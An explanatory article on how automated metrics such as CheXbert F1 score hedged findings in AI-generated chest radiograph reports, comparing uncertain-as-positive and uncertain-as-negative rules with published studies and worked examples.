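# Scoring hedged findings in generated radiology reports: positive, negative or partial credit

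## Hedged findings and how generated reports are scored

Radiologists write reports to tell the doctor who ordered an image what it shows. AI systems can now write these reports directly from chest X-rays, and their developers need to know how good the reports are. Radiologists cannot read every draft from every version of a model, so software does much of the grading. It compares the machine's report (the candidate) with the one a radiologist wrote for the same image (the reference).

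A chest radiograph shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The patch may be consolidation, which means fluid, pus or cells have filled spaces that should hold air, as happens in pneumonia. Three systems describe it as "consolidation", "possible consolidation" and "no consolidation". If an expert reading of the image finds consolidation, the first description is right and the third is wrong; if it finds none, the reverse is true. It is much less clear how to score the second, which is a hedged finding, meaning one stated as neither definitely present nor definitely absent. A scorer can count it as present, as absent or as a separate category, or give it partial credit, and each choice rewards a different way of writing reports.

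Hedged findings are common in radiology reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, labels consolidation as uncertain in 12.78% of training studies and as positive in only 6.78%. Some developers now train their systems to hedge. The training recipe in *UR2-MLLM* (2026) includes a step that rewrites findings in hedged language where the radiologist expressed doubt. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 common hedging phrases, and how likely a finding is when a report uses each phrase is a separate question.

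### From two texts to one score

Scoring usually starts with a labeler, a program that takes a report and marks each finding on a fixed list as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned (often called "blank"). It labels the generated report and the reference report separately, without using the image.

The CheXpert labeler uses hand-written rules to find phrases that name a finding, classify each mention, and combine the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. If there are no positive mentions, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if there are only negative mentions, it is negative. So a report with "possible consolidation" in one line and plain "consolidation" in another is labeled positive despite the hedge. The labeler checks for hedges like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" before it checks for negation, because they contain a word that normally signals a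 denial.

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a neural network that gives the same four outputs. An early version, trained only on the older labeler's output, recognised "cannot be entirely excluded" as a hedge, although the rules had no entry for it. CheXbert produces the labels for a widely used score for generated reports, usually called CheXbert F1.

The standard scores require a yes or no for each finding, so the labeler's four outputs have to be reduced to two. Positive becomes 1, negative becomes 0, and "not mentioned" becomes 0 by convention. "Uncertain" has no obvious value, and published scorers disagree on how to treat it. The choice is harder to see in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), because the labeler is a language model that outputs only 0 or 1, leaving no "uncertain" label to inspect.

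With everything at 0 or 1, the scorer compares the candidate's answer with the truth and counts three things: true positives (TP), findings that the candidate asserts and that are real; false positives (FP), findings that it asserts and that are not; and false negatives (FN), real findings that it fails to assert. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

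Precision is the share of asserted findings that are correct, recall is the share of real findings that the candidate asserts, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Studies that cover many findings average the scores across them. For example, *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) takes the unweighted mean of F1 over 13 findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

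None of these formulas includes true negatives, the cases where the candidate correctly leaves a finding unasserted. Scoring hedges as positive makes "possible consolidation" a true positive when the radiograph shows consolidation and a false positive when it doesn't. Scoring them as negative makes it a false negative when the radiograph shows consolidation and otherwise a true negative, which does not affect F1.

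All of this assumes that the labeler detects the hedge, which it may not. Irvin and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.924 for detecting uncertain consolidation in Stanford reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the same labeler on reports from a Boston hospital and got 0.214. The Boston figure is rough because only 17 of the reports hedged on consolidation, but the labeler detected just 3 of them.

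It can also be unclear what a hedge applies to. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and Moll, 2025) includes a sample output in which the labeler marks consolidation as uncertain. The labeled sentence opens with "Patchy consolidation" and goes on to call it "suggestive of atelectasis or early airspace disease" (atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung). A human reader could fairly object that the consolidation is stated as definite and only its cause is hedged.

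### Where U-Ones and U-Zeros come from

The two simplest conventions, U-Zeros and U-Ones, were named before they were used in scoring. Irvin and colleagues wanted to train image classifiers, networks that take a radiograph and output the probability of each finding. The labeler extracted their training labels from reports, and many of those labels were "uncertain". The team tried five ways of handling the uncertain labels: ignoring them, turning them all into 0 (U-Zeros), turning them all into 1 (U-Ones), letting a first network fill them in, and keeping "uncertain" as a third class.

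They then tested the trained networks on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For atelectasis, U-Ones scored higher than U-Zeros, 0.858 to 0.811. For consolidation, U-Zeros scored higher, 0.932 to 0.899, but even the widest gap among the five approaches on that finding was not statistically significant. They concluded that different findings call for different approaches.

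When a classifier is being trained, a wrongly mapped label is one noisy example among many thousands, and a separate test against expert readings later shows whether the noise did harm. When a report is being scored, the mapping directly determines the mark, and no later step corrects it. When Irvin and colleagues compared report labels with expert readings of the images, they computed an upper bound by treating every uncertain label as correctly resolved and a lower bound by treating every one as wrongly resolved, rather than using either mapping.

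In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) used the U-Zeros and U-Ones mappings to turn report labels into yes-or-no answers, which they compared with expert readings of 500 studies. With CheXbert as the labeler, F1 for atelectasis was 0.30 under U-Zeros and 0.51 under U-Ones. The reports, labeler and images were the same in both runs. Radiologists wrote these reports, but the arithmetic is the same for generated ones.

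From here on, uncertain-as-positive means the U-Ones rule applied to scoring, and uncertain-as-negative means the U-Zeros rule.

### Whose hedge, whose truth, and what silence means

Disputes about these rules often run together three questions that have separate answers.

A hedge may appear in the candidate report, the reference report or both, and a scorer can apply the same rule to both texts. X-iZhang's *f1chexbert.py*, a scoring script for generated reports, converts positive and uncertain labels to 1 in both and everything else to 0. A shared rule also changes how the radiologist's hedges in the reference are counted. If uncertain counts as positive, a radiologist's "possible consolidation" becomes a positive finding, and a candidate that omits it is scored as missing a finding. If uncertain counts as negative, a candidate that asserts consolidation is scored as making a false finding,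 while one that copies the radiologist's hedge word for word gets a true negative, which F1 ignores. One could reasonably use different rules for the candidate and the reference.

A generated report can be scored against the reference report (report truth) or against what experts see when they read the radiograph afresh (image truth). Most automatic scoring uses report truth because it costs less than new expert readings, but the two differ more than an outsider would expect. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared one radiologist's labels of 500 report summaries with the majority vote of five radiologists on the matching images. The average F1 was 0.561 when every uncertain label was resolved in the reports' favour and 0.470 when every one was resolved against them.

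In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 chest X-rays to one group of radiologists and the matching reports to another. The image readers found consolidation in 143 studies and the report readers in 257, and agreement between them was poor (F1 of 0.45). Hedging probably explains part of the excess, since Olatunji, Yao and colleagues note that radiologists writing reports may prefer to mention a borderline finding with caveats when an image labeler would leave it out.

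More recent results are similar. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged reports against the images and found 30 of the 97 reference reports clinically inadmissible. When the reference report is treated as the truth, a generated report loses marks for correctly describing something the reference left out. Across ten generated reports for each imaging study, CheXbert F1, with hedges counted as not positive, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts (rank correlation −0.126, confidence interval −0.339 to 0.093). The interval includes zero, all the generated reports came from one model, and the paper did not test another rule for hedges, so the result casts doubt on the whole pipeline but does not show that any one convention is at fault.

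Image truth also has problems. The radiologist who wrote the report often knew the patient's history and had earlier films. Jain and colleagues give the example of "decreased pulmonary edema", which makes sense only in comparison with a previous image; the experts who saw the new image alone marked edema (fluid in the lungs) as absent. Expert readers hedge as well. For CheXpert they could choose between present, "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and absent, and the researchers then counted "likely" as positive and "unlikely" as negative. The image truth in that dataset therefore also depends on a convention for hedges, though a finer one than the labeler allows.

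Scoring also depends on whether a finding that a report doesn't mention counts as negative. In the Boston data, the labeler marked consolidation positive in 4.6% of reports, negative in 3.5% and uncertain in 1.3%. About nine reports in ten don't mention it, so this choice determines most of the consolidation labels. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) gave the usual argument for counting them as negative in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, an early use of the CheXpert labeler to grade generated text. They reasoned that each disease is rare, and rarer still when the report doesn't mention it, so the chance of disease in those cases is close enough to zero.

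That is defensible as an average over all patients, but it works much less well for the patients who have the finding. Olatunji and colleagues found that radiologists often leave out whatever calls for no action, such as changes that earlier films already showed. In the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, 101 had an enlarged heart on the image and a negative label from the report, partly because intensive-care reports tend not to mention a large heart unless something has changed. There were 16 such studies for consolidation, but fewer than 50 of the 500 had consolidation at all, so the report labels missed about a third of the cases or more. Similarly, Olatunji and colleagues' report readers missed 37% of the consolidation that the image readers saw.

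How a scoring method treats unmentioned findings affects whether a generator does better by hedging or by leaving a finding out. If omission and denial receive the same score, an unsure system can omit the finding and score no worse than if it had denied it.

### Four imaginary report writers

An invented test set of 100 radiographs allows the conventions to be compared on equal terms. An expert reading finds consolidation in 30 of the radiographs, far more than in an ordinary hospital sample, but this number keeps the counts easy to follow. Four imaginary generators each write one report per radiograph, and every report mentions consolidation. These candidate reports are scored against image truth, and only they contain hedges, so the conventions differ only in how they treat those hedges.

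| Generator | Asserts consolidation | Hedges | Denies consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (18 have it) | 20 (10 have it) | 60 (2 have it) |
| B | 0 | 40 (28 have it) | 60 (2 have it) |
| C | 40 (28 have it) | 0 | 60 (2 have it) |
| D | 20 (18 have it) | 80 (12 have it) | 0 |

Generator A asserts consolidation in the 20 radiographs where it is nearly always present, hedges on the 20 where the odds are even, and denies it in the 60 where it is rare. Generator B denies it in the same 60 but says "possible consolidation" for the other 40, so it over-hedges where consolidation is nearly always present. Generator C also denies it in the same 60 but asserts it in the other 40, so it over-commits where the odds are even. Generator D asserts it in the same 20 as A and hedges on the other 80, though only 12 of those have consolidation, so it over-hedges where consolidation is rare.

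All four work from the same reading of the images. Anyone with A's reports could produce B's, C's or D's by changing a few words, but couldm't recover A's reports from any of the others, because those three merge groups that A keeps apart. A convention that ranks one of them above A therefore rewards discarding information, at least for readers who know how to use a hedge.

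## How likely a finding is when a report hedges it

Generator A's hedges are worth keeping only if "possible consolidation" gives the reader information about the patient. The invented test set was designed so that it does. Real radiologists rarely attach a probability to the phrase, so a scorer that counts it as positive, negative or partial credit has to assume one. Some researchers estimate that probability by asking people what they take a phrase to mean. Others check later evidence and count how many patients had the finding. Asking people is much easier, but the two methods don't always give the same answer.

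### Honest doubt and evasion

Radiologists usually use "hedging" as a criticism. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes it from the appropriate expression of uncertainty and borrows an older definition of a hedge as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". In McCoubrie's view, reading images is a matter of probabilities, so nearly every study leaves some doubt, and a radiologist who states it clearly is doing the job properly. McCoubrie objects to vague qualifiers that radiologists add to protect themselves, and cites evidence that hedging is no defence against liability.

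Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, admits that almost all radiologists occasionally avoid commitment, and quotes a colleague's advice to "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it". Brady lists "possible" among the words that weaken a report, but also "no definite" and "no gross", so radiologists can over-hedge when they report that a finding is absent too. Hoang, quoted in Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, says some radiologists write "likely" or "possible" even when the diagnosis is certain, and suggests that they do so because of inexperience, fear of being sued, or a belief that imaging is never definitive.

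The same hedged wording can express honest doubt or evasion, and only the image or what later happens to the patient can show which, so counting hedges isn't enough. In *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) counted certainty phrases in reports at a Karachi hospital before and after teaching sessions on wording. They found 82 phrases in 40 CT and MRI reports before the teaching, 47 in 50 reports after the first session, and 57 in 50 after the second. They regard this drop from about two phrases per report to about one as an improvement, but they didn't check the diagnoses, and each sample came from different patients. The radiologists may have dropped needless hedges, started to overcommit, or had easier cases.

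### What the doubt is about

A hedge can apply to a finding's cause and not to its presence. "Possible consolidation" hedges the presence, whereas "opacity, possibly pneumonia" states that there is an opacity (a patch that looks whiter than it should) and hedges only its cause. Zafar and colleagues give an example from the abdomen, where a radiologist is confident of a lesion near the outlet of the bile duct but says only that it "possibly" started in the pancreas. A scorer has to decide how to treat that hedge when scoring the report for a pancreatic origin, but not when scoring it for the lesion.

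Chest reports often combine the two kinds of doubt. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* quotes a sentence in which a radiologist describes an opacity in the left lung, says that it may reflect edema or an infection, and adds that atelectasis is less likely. The opacity is stated firmly, while all three explanations are hedged, with atelectasis judged the less likely one.

The most common hedging word in that paper's data is "or", which signals doubt about a finding 373 times, compared with 239 for "likely" and 215 for "may". A radiologist who writes "atelectasis or pneumonia" may be quite sure that the patient has one of them. A scorer that handles each finding separately can't represent this, because it treats either both findings as asserted or both as unasserted.

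Some hedges also suggest that a finding is present ("likely") and others that it is absent ("less likely"), yet a labeler with a single "uncertain" label can give it to both. "Cannot be excluded", which occurs 71 times, is harder to classify. Radiologists often use it, or the similar "difficult to exclude", when they see no clear sign of a finding but the image can't rule out a small one. In several of the paper's examples, the report says there is no large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and then that a trace is difficult to exclude. The two statements concern different amounts of fluid, so a single "effusion" label can't record both.

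### Putting 42 phrases on one scale

Paloma Rabaey, Jong Hak Moon and colleagues tried to replace the single "uncertain" label with a probability for each hedged finding. They started from Lunguage, a set of 1,473 chest X-ray reports from the Boston data, whose annotations mark each finding as definite or tentative. They drew 2,066 pairs from the tentative findings, each made up of a finding and the sentence that hedges it. They called the enlarged dataset, which includes the probabilities, Lunguage++.

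They first had a language model pick out the words in each sentence that cast doubt on the finding, then kept every phrase that appeared at least ten times, which produced the list of 42. They removed "difficult to assess" because it describes a limitation of the image more than doubt about the finding.

Earlier researchers had asked experts to rate phrases one at a time, but the experts disagreed too much for the ratings to be reliable. Rabaey's team instead ranked the phrases by comparing them in pairs. They showed a language model two sentences from real reports, with the name of the finding masked, and asked which expressed more certainty that the finding was present. The 42 phrases make 861 pairs, and each pair appeared ten times with different example sentences. Four models (Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma) judged all 8,610 comparisons. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for competitive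 games, treated each comparison as a match and gave every phrase a score. The scores ranged from 7.07 for "less likely" to 43.44 for "most likely".

Two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners checked the ranking by each judging the same 50 pairs of phrases. On average they agreed with the ranking on 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The internist agreed most often (86%) and one of the general practitioners least often (66%). This is decent support for the ranking's broad order.

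A phrase can mean different things in different sentences. "Probably pneumonia given patient history" does not convey quite the same certainty as "probably pneumonia". So the team also scored each of the 2,066 sentences separately, by having the models compare it with example sentences for the ranked phrases. Finally, they converted each score, μ, into a probability, p, with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

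p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(μ − μ₀)))

Here μ₀ is the score at which the probability is one half, and α controls how steeply the curve rises. Two radiologists each read ten sentences containing "less likely" and ten containing "most likely", and estimated the probability of the finding in each. Their estimates averaged 0.170 for "less likely" and 0.839 for "most likely". These two points determine the curve, giving α = 0.089 and μ₀ = 24.89.

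The mean probability over all 2,066 hedged findings was 0.459, with a standard deviation of 0.185 and a range from 0.102 to 0.892. So hedges that a standard labeler would lump together as "uncertain" run from roughly one chance in ten to nine in ten. The share of mentions that radiologists hedge also differs greatly from finding to finding:

| Finding | Asserted outright | Denied outright | Hedged | Share of mentions hedged | Mean probability when hedged |
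|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 32 | 193 | 214 | 48.7% | 0.423 |
| Atelectasis | 408 | 11 | 255 | 37.8% | 0.536 |
| Consolidation | 90 | 316 | 77 | 15.9% | 0.447 |
| Pneumothorax | 43 | 854 | 11 | 1.2% | 0.480 |

The hedging rate for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) is very low largely because radiologists mention it mostly to deny it. Leaving out the denials, they hedged 11 of the remaining 54 mentions, or 20%. The same calculation gives 46% for consolidation and 87% for pneumonia. A radiograph shows the opacity in pneumonia but not the infection that causes it, so it isn't surprising that radiologists seldom assert pneumonia outright. The rule for scoring hedges therefore determines the score for most mentions of pneumonia that aren't denials.

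The mean of 0.459 is easy to overinterpret because nobody assigned a probability to the 40 phrases between the two anchors. Their values come from the models' ranking and an assumed sigmoid curve. They also depend on the anchors. Slides on the American College of Radiology's website reproduce a scale proposed by Panicek and Hricak, in which "consistent with" means more than 90%, "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25% and "unlikely" less than 10%. If the lower anchor were that scale's 0.25 for "less likely" instead of 0.170, and everything else stayed the same, a sentence with the average score of 22.62 would move from a probability of 0.45 to 0.52. Whether the typical hedge falls above or below one half therefore depends on two radiologists' judgments of ten sentences.

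Rabaey's team accept that two radiologists are too few and that their ranking depends on how language models behave. A more basic limit for scoring is that they didn't compare the probabilities with the radiographs or with what happened to the patients. The 0.447 for consolidation therefore measures how strongly the wording suggests consolidation, not the share of those patients who had it.

### The same phrase, read differently

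A single probability for each phrase also assumes that readers roughly agree on what it means. da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, tested this at a cancer centre in São Paulo, where 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors placed ten common terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Here are five of the terms:

| Term | Radiologists: mean (range) | Referring doctors: mean (range) |
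|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.21 (1–10) | 9.24 (6–10) |
| Suspicious | 8.20 (6–10) | 7.44 (5–9) |
| Probably | 7.75 (3–10) | 8.03 (6–9) |
| Possible/possibly | 6.93 (2–9) | 7.79 (5–9) |
| Less likely/less probable | 3.00 (1–7) | 3.35 (1–7) |

The averages are close, but individual ratings varied widely. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.35. At least one radiologist rated "possible" at 2, and at least one rated it at 9. The two groups also ranked some words differently. Radiologists rated "suspicious" clearly stronger than "possible", while the referring doctors rated "possible" slightly stronger. A radiologist at this hospital who chose "possible" to sound doubtful might well have sounded fairly confident to the doctor reading the report. The ratings measure only relative strength, so a mean of 6.93 for "possible" doesn't mean a 69%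 chance.

A survey by Grant and colleagues, reported by Health Imaging, was more encouraging. Radiologists and emergency physicians shared an understanding of 17 out of 18 phrases. "Most likely", "likely" and "probable" were among the most precise, although trainees took "probable" to mean a lower probability than senior staff did. The survey was small and limited to one hospital. It doesn't necessarily contradict the Brazilian survey, where the two groups' averages were close for many terms even though individuals differed widely. Averages may be good enough for grading thousands of reports at once, but they are a worse guide to what one doctor will understand from one report.

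In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) model each certainty phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose two parameters set its centre and width. They argue that a single number can't show that one person may use a phrase for a range of probabilities, or that different people may use it for different ranges. They fitted the curves for the radiology phrases to a survey of 142 radiologists. The curve for "may represent" is broad and centred near 50%, according to MIT News.

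Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with "maybe", for which they suggest the distribution Beta(2,2). Its density at probability x is 6x(1 − x), so the mean is 0.5, but nearly a third of the weight lies below 0.25 or above 0.75. Replacing "maybe" with 0.5 keeps the mean but hides how often a speaker means, or a listener hears, something quite different. Anyone who awards credit according to a phrase's probability has to decide how to handle that spread.

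### How often the finding is really there

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of pneumonia should have it. If readers take "possible" to mean a 50% chance, Generator A's use of the word is about right, since 10 of its 20 hedged radiographs show consolidation. Generator B's "possible" understates the likelihood, since 28 of its 40 hedged radiographs (70%) show consolidation, and Generator D's overstates it, since only 12 of 80 (15%) do.

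Wang and colleagues applied this test to radiologists. They collected 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital, each with a chest X-ray report and a report on a CT scan done within 12 hours. CT shows far more detail, so they treated the CT report as the truth. A language model extracted each condition and its certainty phrase from both reports. Conditions that radiologists described with weak phrases such as "possibly" were present more often than the survey meanings of those phrases implied, while conditions described with strong phrases such as "likely" were present less often.

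The pattern also depended on the condition. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. Under the researchers' method, radiologists reporting edema would replace some uses of "likely", and even of "present", with "may". These results call for some caution because patients who get a CT scan within hours of an X-ray are probably not typical, and because the CT reports contain their own hedges, which the researchers had to convert into probabilities. The researchers also judged confidence against what 142 surveyed radiologists took the phrases to mean, so a different survey would change the results somewhat.

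Individual habits also make hedges harder to interpret. One radiologist in the Boston data often wrote "may", another preferred "likely", and their calibration differed. Health Imaging described a study by Callen and colleagues of more than 600,000 reports, in which the use of uncertain terms varied markedly between radiologists and was more common in chest imaging than in musculoskeletal imaging. AI systems can have such habits too. After reinforcement learning with all of its rewards switched on, the generator in *UR2-MLLM* concentrated its hedging on the most frequent hedging words and overused them. If a generator writes "likely" mainly because the word is common, there is little reason to expect the findings it calls "likely" to be present as often as those a radiologist calls "likely".

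The clearest evidence that findings reported with more certainty are more often present comes from a different part of the body, the appendix. Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewed 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis at a hospital in Bangkok. One radiologist, who didn't know the outcomes, sorted the reports into negative, indeterminate and positive by the wording of their conclusions. They then compared these categories with the final diagnoses, which came from surgery and pathology or, for patients who had no operation, from the hospital's discharge records. Appendicitis was the final diagnosis in 393 patients (40%).

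Two other radiologists read the 152 indeterminate reports without looking at the scans. They judged what the original radiologist had meant, counting a likelihood below 10% as negative and one above 90% as positive. If they disagreed, the report stayed indeterminate.

| Stated certainty | Reports, original wording | Of these, had appendicitis | Reports, after rereading | Of these, had appendicitis |
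|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 4 (0.8%) | 512 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 54 (35.5%) | 119 | 53 (44.5%) |
| Positive | 352 | 335 (95.2%) | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

Appendicitis became much more common as the stated certainty rose, so patients with hedged reports had an intermediate risk. Counting all the hedged reports as positive would have been wrong for 98 patients, and counting them all as negative would have been wrong for 54.

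The rereading cut the share of indeterminate reports from 15.5% to 12.0%. All 33 reports that changed category became negative, and judging by the counts, only one of those patients had appendicitis. In one example, the original radiologist had described a borderline appendix and written that acute appendicitis "cannot be excluded". Both readers took this to mean that the appendix was normal. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues conclude that a good part of the indeterminacy came from imprecise language rather than real diagnostic doubt. They may be right, but some of it probably came from their own procedure, because the first reader was told to choose "indeterminate" whenever the wording was unclear.

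The borders between categories in their word list can be arbitrary. The list puts "likely" in the positive category but "probable" in the indeterminate one, although many readers would treat the two as synonyms. It also puts "less likely" in the same category as "probable", so the 35.5% is an average over phrases that suggest a finding is present and phrases that suggest it is absent.

A finer scale would probably have separated some of these patients. The team also graded each case by a fixed rule that combined the width of the appendix with three signs of inflammation and had two middle grades, "possible" and "probable", instead of one. With a width cutoff of 6 mm, 12.5% of the "possible" cases and 70.0% of the "probable" cases were appendicitis. With a cutoff of 7 mm, 19.4% and 76.2% were. Patients in the middle can therefore have very different risks, but the rule graded what the scan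 showed, not the radiologists' wording, so radiologists might not use two middle phrases as consistently.

The outcomes may also be biased, because surgeons remove the appendix, and pathologists examine it, mostly in patients whose reports point towards appendicitis. A mild case that settled by itself after a negative report could have entered the data as a correct negative, which would make the negative reports look more accurate than they were.

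The rate of appendicitis among hedged reports also depends on how common appendicitis is among the patients scanned. In this study, 40% of all patients had appendicitis, compared with 35.5% of those with indeterminate reports, so an indeterminate report changed the chance of disease only slightly. The radiologists gave indeterminate reports for 54 of the 393 patients with appendicitis (13.7%) and 98 of the 590 without it (16.6%). If they hedged at the same rates in a hospital where only 10% of scanned patients had appendicitis, then among 1,000 patients they would hedge on about 14 of the 100 with the disease and 149 of the 900 without it. Only about 8% of the hedged reports would then belong to patients with appendicitis.

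## Counting a hedged finding as positive

Under uncertain-as-positive, "possible consolidation" gets the same mark as "consolidation". This is a bold rule, since hedges include both "less likely" and "most likely", but it is commonly used and there is a serious clinical argument for it.

### The rule and where it applies

When the rule applies to the candidate report alone, a scorer turns the labeler's "uncertain" into 1 and compares the result with a truth from elsewhere, such as expert readings of the image. When the rule applies to both reports, the same conversion also produces the truth:

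| Reference report | Candidate asserts | Candidate hedges | Candidate denies or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | True positive | True positive | False negative |
| Hedges | True positive | True positive | False negative |
| Denies or omits | False positive | False positive | True negative |

The top two rows are identical, and so are the columns for asserting and hedging. A candidate report gets full credit if it contains "consolidation" where the radiologist wrote "possible consolidation", or if it contains a hedged finding where the radiologist was sure.

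Developers can adopt this rule without noticing. X-iZhang's scoring script has a second mode that keeps "uncertain" as a separate value, but its evaluator always uses the default mode, which counts uncertain findings as positive.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) groups positive and uncertain labels together in its error rates. If the reference report asserts or hedges a finding, leaving it out of the candidate report counts as an omission, and denying it counts as a "wrong value". If the reference denies the finding, asserting or hedging it counts as a hallucination. Separating omissions from denials improves on F1, which does not distinguish them, but a cautious "possible" still counts as a full hallucination. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses the rule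 more narrowly, to test a version of CheXbert retrained to label a model's reasoning.

The rule's one practical advantage is that mislabeling a hedge as an assertion doesn't change the score. Smit and colleagues give the example of a report in which consolidation "would be impossible to exclude on this single study". The older CheXpert labeler marked consolidation positive and CheXbert marked it uncertain, but the rule converts both labels to 1.

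Even when hedged findings count as positive, mistaking a hedge for a denial lowers a labeler's sensitivity (recall). In *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) counted uncertain labels as positive when they tested a labeler for German reports. An annotator had marked pneumothorax as positive in 62 test reports and uncertain in 11. The labeler's sensitivity was 0.819, so it missed about 13 of these 73 reports. It recognised only 3 of the 11 hedges, and the other 8 may account for most of the misses. On a second set of reports, whose yes-or-no labels came from the radiographs, sensitivity was 0.997. Wollek and colleagues attributed the gap to the conversion of uncertain labels.

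### The argument from what readers do

The clinical argument is that a report should help a doctor decide what to do. A hedge alerts the doctor to a possible finding, and the doctor will then check for it. This prevents a missed diagnosis, which is a worse error than a false alarm. On this view, "possible consolidation" is as useful to the doctor as "consolidation" and deserves the same credit.

Whether a hedge alerts anyone depends on the phrase. Wollek and colleagues list "unwahrscheinlich", German for "unlikely", among their uncertainty phrases. Their conversion therefore counts a report that calls pneumothorax unlikely as positive for pneumothorax, and it is hard to imagine a doctor reading it that way.

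Some "uncertain" labels don't come from hedges. Irvin and colleagues' labeler can mark "heart size is stable" as uncertain, which a radiologist might write about a normal or an enlarged heart. This is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. In the 900 German test reports, the annotator marked an enlarged heart as positive in 166 and uncertain in 338, so counting uncertain labels as positive triples the number of reports that count as describing an enlarged heart. Alerts also become less useful when repeated. If every report says "possible consolidation", as most of Generator D's do, a doctor can't use the phrase to decide which patients to worry about.

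The claim that an alerted doctor will check has some support. *Ran Score* (2026), a method for scoring reports with a language model, says that diagnostic uncertainty prompts further investigation or follow-up in clinical practice. But it uses this as a reason to leave uncertain cases out of its reference standard, which seems a more natural conclusion than counting them as positive. If "possible consolidation" leads to another scan and "consolidation" leads to antibiotics, a score that treats the two reports as the same misses their different effects on the patient.

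Whether a miss is worse than a false alarm depends on the finding, and follow-up has drawbacks of its own. Even if a miss were always worse, the argument would justify only half of the uncertain-as-positive rule, the generous credit for hedges on real findings. The rule also penalizes a mistaken hedge as heavily as a mistaken assertion. The penalty for the hedge should be smaller, because a doctor who merely checks a hedged finding does less harm than one who treats a finding that isn't there.

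### Are hedged findings usually there?

Another defence, which doesn't depend on what doctors do next, is that counting hedged findings as positive is usually right if most of them are real. Some radiologists do seem to hedge on findings they believe are real. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that more conservative radiologists may choose "uncertain" even when the evidence points to a likely finding. Irvin and colleagues similarly suspected that radiologists used "possible atelectasis" to name the most likely explanation.

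The best-known numbers, including the wide gap for atelectasis, come from Jain and colleagues (2021). With CheXbert as the labeler, U-Ones also averaged higher than U-Zeros across eight categories (0.53 against 0.48). For edema the gain was small (0.53 against 0.49) and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and for pleural effusion both mappings scored 0.66. The reports came from one hospital and were written in 2017 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how current systems hedge.

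There is a more basic problem with this evidence, which is that F1 can go up even when most of the hedged findings are absent. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals A + R, where A is the number of findings asserted (TP + FP) and R is the number of real findings (TP + FN). Start with the hedges counted as negative. Now take a group of h hedges, of which k are real, and count them as positive instead:

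F1 before = 2TP / (A + R)

F1 after = (2TP + 2k) / (A + R + h)

The change adds 2k to the top of the fraction and h to the bottom. That raises the fraction whenever 2k/h is larger than the fraction was before, which is the same as saying:

k/h > (F1 before) / 2

Counting a group of hedged findings as positive raises F1 whenever the fraction of them that are actually present exceeds half the current F1. This assumes that the ground truth stays fixed, as it does with image labels. If the rule also counts hedged findings in the reference report as positive, R changes too.

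*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a general version for classifiers with calibrated probabilities. Such a classifier maximizes F1 by asserting every finding whose probability is at least half of that maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and it is often far lower. For atelectasis, with an F1 of 0.30 under U-Zeros, it is 15%. The large gain under U-Ones therefore doesn't, by itself, show that most atelectasis hedges were right.

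It is possible to work out how many were right from the radiologist's labels of the same reports in *VisualCheXbert*. Jain and colleagues didn't publish the number of correct hedges, but their agreement scores and counts of disagreements together determine it for four findings:

| Finding | Hedged in report | Of these, present on image | Half of F1 with hedges negative | F1 with hedges negative | F1 with hedges positive |
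|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 88 | 49 (56%) | 14% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Edema | 24 | 11 (46%) | 24% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Enlarged heart | 10 | 4 (40%) | 22% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Pleural effusion | 24 | 5 (21%) | 34% | 0.68 | 0.66 |

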